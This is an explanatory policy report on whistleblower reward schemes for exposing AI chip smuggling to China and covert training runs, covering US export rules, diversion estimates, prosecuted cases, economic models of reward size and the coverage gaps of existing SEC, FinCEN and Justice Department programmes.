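# Whistleblower rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips and covert training runs

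## What is illicit AI compute use, and how does it come to light?

Whistleblower rewards for illicit AI compute use are payments a government offers to people who report hidden breaches of the rules on advanced AI chips. AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United States restricts who may buy those chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large numbers of them. Some proposals would also limit or monitor the training of the largest models.

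Breaches of such rules are hard to see from outside. A crate of smuggled servers looks like any other crate, and a data centre looks the same from the street whatever its machines are computing. But large breaches need staff, who learn some of what is happening. A whistleblower is a person who reports a suspected violation to an authority, usually from inside knowledge. A reward programme is a standing scheme in which an authority pays people whose information leads to a defined result, such as a fine.

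### Why AI models need so many chips

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images, which takes many small calculations running at the same time, and training an AI model is similar. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the GPUs in greatest demand. Its H100, released in 2022, is still the usual standard of comparison, although later chips such as the H200 and B200 are more powerful.

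A single chip would take far too long to train a leading AI model. Training a leading model of 2023 took about 10^25 arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so one chip would need about 800 years. Ten thousand chips that shared the work perfectly would need about a month. Anyone who wants to train such a model on smuggled hardware therefore has to order, pay for, ship, power and cool thousands of chips, which involves people at every step.

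### What US export controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces export controls. In October 2022 it began requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips above certain performance levels to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. BIS may refuse a licence application.

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny license applications to export advanced chips to China. It now considers applications for some of these chips, including the Nvidia H200, case by case if the exporter meets conditions such as independent testing in the United States, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The same model of chip can therefore be exported legally or illegally, and someone who sees only the shipment may not know which.

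Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on the buyer's parent company as well as the delivery address. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement covers subsidiaries anywhere in the world if their parent company is headquartered in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

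BIS writes rules, decides on licences, inspects goods after delivery, and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face extra restrictions. It also has its own criminal investigators, such as Fox (2025), the special agent in its Office of Export Enforcement who swore to the complaint in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*. The Justice Department brings the prosecutions, often after joint work by BIS and the FBI.

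### Diversion, remote use and covert training

Diversion means moving a controlled chip or server to a buyer, country or use that its export rules forbid. Typically, the hardware leaves the United States openly for a country where no export licence is needed, then goes on to China without the required licence. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence until November 2026, when BIS imposed licence requirements on both, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

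In forbidden remote use, a Chinese company rents computing time on chips in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia, and sends its data and instructions over the internet. This looked lawful for years because BIS had advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice.

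That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or the other D:5 countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from the news site TechCrunch.

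Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. A supplier cannot avoid responsibility by declining to ask questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and that a data centre's refusal to identify its customers is a warning sign to the supplier.

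It is less clear whether earlier rentals broke the law. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with open disbelief, because the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting and companies had acted as if it was allowed. WilmerHale's lawyers also doubt the legal basis for the new rule, since BIS had previously backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. An employee who reports a rental contract from early 2026 therefore cannot be sure that it was a violation.

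A covert training run is the secret training of a large AI model in breach of a law or agreement that requires the developer to declare the training, limit it or open it to monitoring. A company that secretly trains an enormous model on lawfully bought chips has done nothing illegal unless a rule on training applies to it.

US export law restricts AI training mainly according to who the customer is. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for companies from China or other embargoed countries raises a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. It added that a foreign firm doing such training could be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule goes further and, as Jones Day notes, requires a licence for remote access used to train or supply models for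 those companies. Neither measure limits the size of a model or requires a developer to announce a training run. Staff in sales, finance and freight offices could witness chip diversion, while engineers and data-centre staff would be most likely to know of a covert training run.

### How much hardware reaches China

The most detailed public estimate of diversion comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The group estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

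ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares different chips using H100-equivalents, defined as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. On Epoch's figures, 400 of the older A100 chips count as 126 H100s.

Epoch tried to measure the flow of smuggled chips into China at both ends. At the export end, its researchers compiled public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro prosecution and press reports of chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nine-tenths of that total. The researchers lowered the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

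Scaling up from detected cases to total smuggling widens the range of estimates the most. Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true detection rate, which a reward programme is meant to raise.

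At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise and outsiders can count them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three online marketplaces. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. Because both numbers are uncertain, the resulting estimate has a long upper tail.

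The estimate from the export end had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate from the Chinese end had a median of about 700,000. Epoch combined the two, giving more weight to the export end because indictments state quantities. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some cases are used in both. Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, though a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

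Epoch's estimate counts only hardware that physically entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The rules generally permitted such rentals when Epoch made the estimate.

### How known cases surfaced

Four of the best-known cases came to light in the following ways, as far as the public record goes.

| Case | What set off the inquiry | Is the source public? |
|---|---|---|
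| TSMC-made silicon in a Huawei AI chip, October 2024 | An outside firm took the product apart | Yes: the research firm TechInsights |
| Server arrests in Singapore, February 2025 | An anonymous tip | No; the government says only that no foreign state supplied it |
| Supermicro indictment, March 2026 | Not stated | No |
| Arrest of Greg Lui in California, October 2026 | Not stated | No |

The Huawei case came to light when TechInsights, which takes electronics apart for paying clients, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, made by TSMC. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, is barred from making them for Huawei, a Chinese firm under US restrictions. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the Commerce Department, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times (2024). TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B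 AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*, citing Reuters, says that TSMC then cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders reportedly matched the die. A teardown works well on products an outsider can obtain, but it can't locate a genuine Nvidia server inside someone else's data centre.

The one clear example of a tip comes from Singapore. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), the minister says that police acted on anonymous information about servers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and that he does not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. Police arrested nine people, and prosecutors at first charged three of them over purchases of about $390 million, according to CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized in connection with Nvidia chip movement* (2026). By November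 2026 the case had grown to five people and six companies, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Shanmugam did not say whether the tipster worked for one of the firms, competed with them or had noticed something odd. The case shows that one tip can start a large investigation, but it provides no evidence about the effect of paying tipsters.

The Supermicro case is the largest so far. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of the server maker Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes sales of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. At least $510 million worth of them allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in spring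 2025. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company. The department says the FBI and BIS investigated the case but does not say how the investigation began.

As the Southeast Asian company's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, and Liaw and the Taiwan manager allegedly worked to have the holds removed, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Gerut's *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (2026) reports that a 2024 board inquiry examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of evasion. David Rybicki, a defence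 lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, concluded that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. If prosecutors are right, that is slightly unfair, because compliance staff had enough doubt to stop shipments and more senior people overrode them. An employee who has been overruled in this way is an obvious candidate to use an outside reporting channel.

Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, is accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) attributes the case to an FBI investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the evidence includes bank records and emails, including one in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian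 official that 27 servers had gone to China. These records may not be what started the case, since investigators could have obtained them after a tip, a bank's report or a customs query.

The lack of information about how the two American cases began should not count as evidence that insiders did or did not tip off the authorities. Prosecutors have good reason to protect a source, and they seldom need to say in an indictment who first alerted them. Four famous cases are also a poor sample of smuggling as a whole, because they exclude the schemes that nobody discovered.

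Researchers also find some chips through public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, to Chinese universities and research institutes. This is a tiny fraction of Epoch's estimate.

### Four instruments for bringing out reports

Governments that want more insiders to come forward can shield them, pay them or let them sue.

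Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm inflicted on someone for reporting. The law can forbid it and give the victim a remedy, such as reinstatement or back pay. At best, these protections leave whistleblowers roughly where they would have been had they kept quiet.

A percentage reward is a share of the money the authority collects from the violator. If the share is 20 per cent and the authority collects a $50 million fine, the whistleblower receives $10 million. If the authority collects nothing, because the violator is bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the whistleblower receives nothing, however good the information was.

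A flat bounty pays a fixed sum, or a sum within a fixed range, regardless of how much the authority collects. It can therefore reward a report that stops a shipment or exposes a foreign buyer with no American assets. The authority has to fund it from a source other than the fine.

A qui tam suit is a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's behalf in return for a share of any money recovered. The whistleblower can file the suit without waiting for an agency to act. The best-known modern law allowing such suits is the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government.

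Payment usually depends on original information, meaning information that comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and that the authority did not already have. A clerk who hands over delivery records the authority has not seen might earn a reward, but would normally earn nothing for forwarding a newspaper article about a smuggling ring.

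## Why would a reward change what an insider does?

An employee who learns that servers are going to China illegally can report it or keep quiet. Legal protection makes reporting less costly, and a reward adds something to gain. A simple formula puts both into one comparison:

Report if (p × s × C × d) + M > r × L

- **p** is the chance that the report ends in a payment. The authority must open an investigation, win a penalty and accept that the tip earned a reward. If the chances of these are 40, 50 and 50 per cent, p is 10 per cent.
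- **s** is the whistleblower's share of the money collected.
- **C** is the money the authority actually collects, which may be far less than the fine it announces.
- **d** is the discount for delay. At a yearly interest rate i, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1 + i)^t dollars today.
- **M** is moral satisfaction, measured as the money the insider would give up to see the violation reported. It is negative for someone who thinks of reporting as betrayal.
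- **r** is the chance of retaliation, and **L** is what retaliation would cost the insider, mostly in lost earnings.

The formula treats a 10 per cent chance of $10 million as equal to a guaranteed $1 million. Most people would prefer the guaranteed million, so a real insider probably needs a larger reward than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that money doesn't change M, which roughly fits the results of a laboratory experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo.

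### A worked example

Suppose a sales manager at a server company knows about a smuggling scheme. If her report succeeds, the government will collect $50 million and pay her 20 per cent, or $10 million. She has a 10 per cent chance of getting it, so her expected reward is $1 million. She would also wait five years, and at 8 per cent interest a dollar in five years is worth 68 cents now. That makes her expected reward worth about $680,000 today.

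But she also has a 40 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million in earnings, an expected loss of $0.6 million. Leaving moral satisfaction aside, her expected gain is $80,000, so she reports. Small changes to the terms can reverse her decision.

| Change to the example | Expected reward today | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $680,000 | Report |
| Share rises to 30 per cent | $1,020,000 | Report |
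| Payment comes after two years | $857,000 | Report |
| Chance of payment falls to 5 per cent | $340,000 | Keep quiet |
| A lawyer takes a third of the reward | $454,000 | Keep quiet |
| The violator is a reseller that can pay only $2 million | $27,000 | Keep quiet |

Because the terms multiply, halving the chance of payment lowers the value of the reward as much as halving the percentage. The reseller is the hardest case. Even if the government gave the insider every dollar it collected from the reseller, her reward would be worth only about $136,000 today. A company that exists to move a few batches of servers may own little that a court can seize, so a generous percentage does not help much.

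Nyreröd's doctoral thesis on reward programmes, *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, puts the typical wait from tip to award at around four years at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, only 2 to 5 per cent of the claims closed each year end in full payment. But about 70 per cent of closed claims are so vague or minor that staff can probably reject them very quickly. Among the rest, the success rate is roughly 7 to 17 per cent, so 10 per cent is a fair guess for an insider with a solid tip.

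The 40 per cent chance of retaliation may be too low for someone whose name becomes public. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) cite an analysis of corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004. In 82 per cent of the cases with named employees, the employees alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These allegations come from prominent cases, and an anonymous tipster should face a lower risk.

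Lawyers usually take 33 to 40 per cent of a reward, according to Nyreröd. If a lawyer charges a third, the manager in the example is better off only if the lawyer raises her chance of payment from 10 per cent to more than 15 per cent. That is quite possible, since an experienced lawyer knows what evidence an agency needs.

### The cost of keeping accomplices quiet

A reward can also affect offenders when nobody reports, because it raises the amount they must pay to keep insiders quiet. In the example, the manager gains $80,000 by reporting, so her employer would have to offer her at least that much for her silence. If the share rises to 30 per cent, she gains $420,000, and ten people in her position would together want $4.2 million. That total is somewhat too high, because rewards usually require original information and not all ten could expect a full reward. But each has a reason to report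 before a colleague does, and someone who accepts hush money can still report later.

Large schemes are especially likely to be reported because more people know about them. If each of ten insiders independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one will is 40 per cent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, that rises to 65 per cent.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024), an essay by a whistleblower lawyer, overstates its case by claiming that whistleblowing "always wins" once the law makes it pay better than taking part in the crime. It does not win against the reseller with $2 million, and offenders can adapt. For example, Nyreröd describes how they can make every employee who knows about the scheme complicit enough to be disqualified from a reward. This is one reason some governments consider leniency for accomplices.

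Employers can also avoid hiring people who seem likely to report them. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, treat this as a hidden drawback of rewards, because honest firms may also pass over a more productive applicant. A smuggling ring might well hire relatives, even if they are less productive.

### What economic models say about the size of a reward

In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) study people who report without payment. Their model is about M in the formula. They consider three possible motives: clearing one's conscience, benefiting society and making the employer suffer. In the model, the government chooses how readily to follow up tips and how heavily to punish the violators it finds through them.

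In the model, the best policy depends on the insider's motive. It is generally neither the maximum penalty nor the routine pursuit of every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. A harsh penalty could backfire, for example, if an employee who wants a smuggling scheme to stop keeps quiet because the fine would close the company and put her colleagues out of work. The model doesn't include rewards, so it can't be used to work out the best size for one.

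Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who can report the employer for a reward. Reporting harms the employee, for example through ostracism or worse job prospects. The employee can also invent a violation, with some chance of success. Givati looks for the reward that is best for society. He does not count the payment as a loss to society, because it only moves money between people, whereas hiring investigators uses up real resources.

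In this model, the best reward rises with how much the employee stands to lose by reporting, because people with more to lose need more money to persuade them. If the loss would be very large, however, the best reward drops to zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to pay people to suffer that loss. As the risk of false reports grows, the best reward also rises at first and then falls to zero. Givati finds that rewards are better than investigators when that risk is small enough.

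The more harm a violation does, the greater the losses to whistleblowers a government should presumably accept before giving up on rewards. A government that regards smuggled AI chips as a serious military threat would accept much greater losses than one dealing with unpaid parking fines.

In a follow-up, *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) looks for the smallest reward that would deter a violation. The logic is that a company breaks the law if its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. Suppose smuggling would earn a company $10 million. If the penalty is $50 million, a 20 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter it. If the penalty is $20 million, the chance has to be 50 per cent, so more insiders must be willing to report and the reward must be larger.

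Less serious violations, which often carry lower penalties, may therefore need larger rewards. A reward set as a percentage of the penalty does the opposite, because a lower penalty means a smaller reward. If the reseller who can pay only $2 million stands to gain $10 million, even a fine he is sure to receive will not deter him, and the government has to rely on prison or on cutting off his supply.

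Givati also argues that rewards should be higher for people who risk more by reporting and in cases where true reports often fail. A young employee at a start-up might need a larger reward than someone about to retire from a car manufacturer. He points out that neither the SEC's nor the IRS's rules for setting awards include any of his factors. Leaving out personal risk may be sensible, because otherwise an agency would have to estimate each person's career prospects, and insiders would find it harder to predict what they would receive.

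Another drawback of very large rewards is that they could discourage employees from reporting internally first. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) models an employee who can warn the company's compliance department before going to the authorities. When the reward is small, the company has little fear of an outside report and commits the crime anyway, so warning it is pointless. A medium-sized reward makes the threat of an outside report credible, so internal warnings become more useful and more common. When the reward is very large, the employee says nothing internally, because stopping the crime would mean losing the money.

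Real rewards do not seem to have reached that level. Iwasaki cites SEC data showing that about 83 per cent of award recipients who worked for the company involved had first raised the problem internally or knew that managers were aware of it. The model also assumes an incorruptible compliance department that can make the crime less profitable, but prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that senior people got round the compliance staff.

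### Percentage or flat sum

A percentage reward pays for itself and grows with the size of the case. But *Whistle Blowing* (Depoorter and De Mot, 2004) argues that tying rewards to the money recovered gives whistleblowers a reason to let a fraud continue too long. In the formula, waiting increases C. With smuggled chips, several more shipments could leave before anyone calls the authorities.

A flat bounty, which replaces s × C in the formula, removes that reason to wait, but it can still be expensive. With a 10 per cent chance of payment after five years, the manager in the example would need a bounty of about $8.8 million to cover her expected loss. With a 50 per cent chance of payment after two years, $1.4 million would be enough. To keep flat bounties modest, a government therefore has to pay them quickly and reliably.

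The right amount also depends on who is likely to know about the violation. Nyreröd reports a median award of about $144,000 in a sample of 3,515 False Claims Act suits, which is a lot for a warehouse worker but very little for a director with valuable shares.

### Caps and floors

A cap limits what the government pays in a single case, but it can make the reward too small to persuade well-paid insiders. With a cap of $1.6 million, which was the limit under a US law on bank fraud, the manager's expected reward falls from $680,000 to about $109,000. Eric Holder, then attorney general, complained in 2014 that this limit was too low to make a banker risk a lucrative career. South Korea's competition authority raised its maximum reward from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012, according to Nyreröd, after early reporting fell short of expectations. The increases show that officials thought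 the earlier maximums were too low, but they don't show that the higher ones worked.

Agencies can also trim large awards without a formal cap. In 2018 the SEC proposed an extra review of awards of $30 million or more. According to JD Supra's *SEC amends whistleblower rules*, the agency dropped the plan in 2020, after strong criticism from whistleblower lawyers, because it believed it already had the power to consider an award's size.

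A floor is the minimum case size for a reward. The SEC requires sanctions of more than $1 million, and the IRS guarantees a reward only above $2 million. Floors save staff from handling minor cases, but they give an insider who knows about one small shipment no financial reason to report it. They may also encourage insiders to wait until a case is large enough. In an experiment that Nyreröd describes, participants read about an employee who had discovered an $800,000 fraud. They thought the employee was more likely to delay reporting if rewards started at $900,000 than at $700,000. Participants were judging an imaginary employee, so the result is only weak evidence of what they would do themselves.

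### Mandatory or discretionary

Under a mandatory scheme, the authority must pay anyone who meets the conditions. This raises p, especially if whistleblowers can appeal. In 2006, Congress replaced the IRS's discretionary rewards of up to 15 per cent with mandatory ones of 15 to 30 per cent and added a right of appeal.

*Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) describes discretionary schemes in which a regulator may pay even if the information does not lead to a successful prosecution. The advantage of such a scheme is that it could reward a tip that stops a shipment of servers at the airport. But insiders have to trust the agency to pay, and the record of the Lacey Act, an American wildlife law, is discouraging. Its rewards are discretionary, have no cap and do not depend on collecting a fine. Nyreröd reports that one of the two responsible agencies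 has paid a few token sums and the other has paid nothing in 40 years.

Agencies can reduce the uncertainty by announcing how they will use their discretion. In 2020 the SEC adopted a presumption that it would pay the maximum 30 per cent on awards of up to $5 million if nothing counted against the whistleblower. Regulation Tomorrow's *New SEC final rule clarifies whistleblower program* (2020) notes that almost three-quarters of award claims were in this range. But Troutman Pepper (2022) reports that the SEC reversed some of its other 2020 changes two years later. Someone who expects to wait four or five years for a payment may reasonably wonder which rules will apply by then.

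### Payment at charging or at collection

Most percentage schemes pay after the authority has collected the money. Paying when prosecutors bring charges would shorten the wait and remove the risk that the whistleblower gets nothing because the defendant wins, flees or goes bankrupt. In the example, if the manager had a 20 per cent chance of payment after two years, a flat bounty of $3.5 million would cover her expected loss, while the original terms would require a reward of $8.8 million.

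Early payment could also make her a more credible witness. Defence lawyers can tell a jury that a witness who will earn millions from a conviction has a reason to lie, and this argument is weaker if she has already received the money. But the government would sometimes pay for accusations that fail in court. It could limit these losses by paying part of the bounty when it files charges and the rest after a conviction.

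### Agency award or private suit

Reporting to an agency can cost almost nothing, so people with weak information may report too. Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that qui tam suits are valuable mainly because they make whistleblowers risk their own money. Suppose two former employees, with no jobs to lose, are each considering a suit that would cost $100,000. One has shipping records and a 10 per cent chance of winning, so her expected reward is $680,000. The other has only a hunch and a 1 per cent chance, so his expected reward is $68,000. Only the one with the records will sue. If the reward doubles, the expected reward for the hunch rises to $136,000, and both will sue. Casey and Niblett conclude that a larger reward can therefore lower the quality of the information the government receives.

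The government's help still seems to matter a great deal in private suits. Casey and Niblett cite figures from September 2009 showing a 95 per cent success rate in False Claims Act cases that the Justice Department joined and 6 per cent in those it did not. Much of the gap may arise because the department joins the strongest cases.

Private suits also give the government less control. Depoorter and De Mot argue that these suits weaken the government's bargaining position and make it harder for officials to consider how one case affects others. With smuggled chips, officials might want to delay a case to protect an intelligence source or negotiate with a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) explains that federal law allows these suits only under the False Claims Act and laws protecting Native Americans, so Congress would have to pass a new law to allow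 them for export violations in general.

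## Which reward programmes already cover AI chips or compute?

The United States has no reward programme specifically for chip export violations. Several programmes for other offences can cover some chip cases, depending on which other laws the smugglers broke and which agency collects the money.

Suppose the sales manager from the earlier example works for an American server maker and learns that a customer in Malaysia is passing its servers to a Chinese internet company without a licence. She reports it, and BIS fines her employer $50 million. BIS has no reward programme of its own. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before Congress, would create one, but for now any reward has to come from another agency.

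### The SEC's programme

Most newer American programmes copy the SEC's, which Congress created in 2010. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money the agency collects in actions with sanctions above $1 million, as The Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) notes. A tip goes through these stages:

1. The whistleblower files a form known as a TCR, short for "tip, complaint or referral". Anyone who wants to stay anonymous must file through a lawyer.
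2. SEC staff assess the tip and decide whether to investigate.
3. If an action produces sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. The whistleblower then has 90 days to apply for an award.
4. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the whistleblower can contest.
5. The SEC makes a final decision and pays once it has collected the money. A whistleblower can appeal to a federal court against a refusal, but not against the size of an award between 10 and 30 per cent.

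The SEC's whistleblower programme can reward someone who reports chip smuggling only if the SEC has its own case under securities law. If a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange falsely told investors that it was obeying export rules, the SEC could fine it for misleading them. An insider at a listed company such as Supermicro might therefore be able to get a reward when an employee of a small private reseller could not.

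Once an SEC action qualifies for an award, the whistleblower can also claim a share of what the Justice Department collects in a criminal case based on the same tip. BIS does not appear to be among the agencies whose penalties count this way.

### The Treasury's programme for money laundering and sanctions

The programme run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which combats money laundering, comes closest to covering chip diversion. The original law, which took effect in January 2021, allowed rewards of up to 30 per cent but set no minimum. It covered only violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires records and reports that help expose money laundering. In December 2022 Congress added sanctions violations, a 10 per cent minimum and a fund to pay the rewards.

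Under FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), a whistleblower can receive a reward only if the Treasury or the Justice Department wins more than $1 million in an action under the Bank Secrecy Act or one of three laws behind US sanctions. The most important of the three is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries during a declared emergency. The proposed rule does not cover actions under the Export Control Reform Act, the main law behind the chip rules.

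The manager would therefore get nothing from FinCEN for the $50 million BIS fine. BIS is outside both departments, and it imposed the fine under a law that the programme does not cover. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the chip bill, calls this a major gap.

A BIS fine can still count as a "related action" if the same tip leads to a qualifying case. Suppose the Chinese buyer is under Treasury sanctions, and the Treasury fines the server maker $2 million for dealing with it. FinCEN could then pay the manager 10 to 30 per cent of the combined $52 million, or $5.2 million to $15.6 million. BIS pointed out this possibility in a 2023 memorandum, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expansive New Bank Secrecy Act/Sanctions Whistleblower Program* and Akin Gump's *New BIS Enforcement Policy Further Encourages Disclosures and Whistleblowers*.

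Many chip cases will not involve a sanctions violation. The United States does not have blanket sanctions on China, and BIS's Entity List is separate from the Treasury's sanctions lists. Sending servers to an ordinary Chinese internet company may therefore break only export law, while sending them to Iran would generally break sanctions law too.

The reward also depends on what prosecutors charge. Under the proposal, FinCEN would count the money from every charge in a case if at least one charge falls under the four laws. Adding a sanctions charge to an export case could therefore make the whole fine count. Adding a charge under the general money-laundering statute might not, because that statute is not one of the four. FinCEN would also exclude forfeited property, which the government takes because of its link to a crime. This is a serious omission for smuggling cases, because the seized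 servers and bank accounts may be worth more than any fine the smuggler can pay.

The programme also covers violations of the Treasury's outbound investment rules, which restrict American investment in some Chinese chip and AI companies, because those rules rest on the same emergency powers law. Some of the restrictions depend on how much computation was used to train the company's model. An employee of an American fund that secretly backed a restricted company could qualify for a reward.

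#### What the manager would have to do

She would have to send her tip to FinCEN. If she first told her employer, the Justice Department or another part of the Treasury, FinCEN would date her report from then, provided she also filed with FinCEN within a "reasonable time". Telling BIS first would not secure the earlier date. The proposal would let FinCEN pass her tip to BIS (Mayer Brown, 2026). BIS could then use it to collect the $50 million without her earning anything.

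A whistleblower who reports to FinCEN could stay anonymous without hiring a lawyer and would not need to be American. A warehouse worker in Malaysia could apply, for example, but FinCEN proposes to exclude foreign officials, such as Malaysian customs officers, to avoid diplomatic trouble. FinCEN seems serious about reaching people abroad. According to its *Program Updates*, it translated a September 2026 bulletin on Iranian finance into seven languages, including Mandarin.

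The programme is only partly working, however. FinCEN opened an online portal for tips in February 2026, and a $300 million fund will be available for awards once the proposed rule is final, according to Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026). The public had until 1 June to comment on the proposal, and FinCEN had not listed a final rule by 23 November. People who have already sent FinCEN tips would not have to resend them when the rule takes effect, but those who have already applied for awards would have to reapply.

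### The Justice Department's awards from forfeited property

The Department of Justice (2024) launched its three-year Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program in August 2024 to cover corporate crimes that other programmes missed. The programme pays awards from forfeited property, and the forfeiture must exceed $1 million after costs. A whistleblower can receive up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million and up to 5 per cent of the next $400 million, for a maximum of $50 million per case.

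If the department forfeited $50 million from the manager's employer, she could receive up to $15 million. But she would have no right to it, because the department has complete discretion over awards and she could not appeal.

It is also unclear whether her tip would cover an eligible subject. The pilot began with four areas: financial institutions, foreign corruption, domestic corruption and health care. In May 2025 the Department of Justice added several more, including sanctions offences and "trade, tariff, and customs fraud", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Adds Procurement Fraud, Tariff, Sanctions and Immigration Violations*. The list of eight areas on the department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page, updated in October 2026, does not mention export controls.

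Some whistleblower lawyers read the list broadly. *Whistleblowers Welcomed* (Quinn 2026) describes export controls as a type of sanction, and a law firm's promotional article in National Law Review claims that the pilot covers export violations involving microchips and servers. But these firms want whistleblowers as clients, and American law generally treats sanctions and export controls as separate subjects, with different statutes and agencies. Officials could perhaps reward a tip about smuggled servers by classifying false shipping papers as trade fraud, but an insider deciding whether to risk her career cannot rely on them to do so.

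The 2024 guidance also excludes people who could have earned a reward from another federal programme for reporting the same scheme. The department advises anyone who is unsure to file with both programmes. That is sensible in a chip case, because FinCEN would not count forfeited property towards a reward, while the pilot pays only from forfeited property.

#### Compliance staff and the 120-day wait

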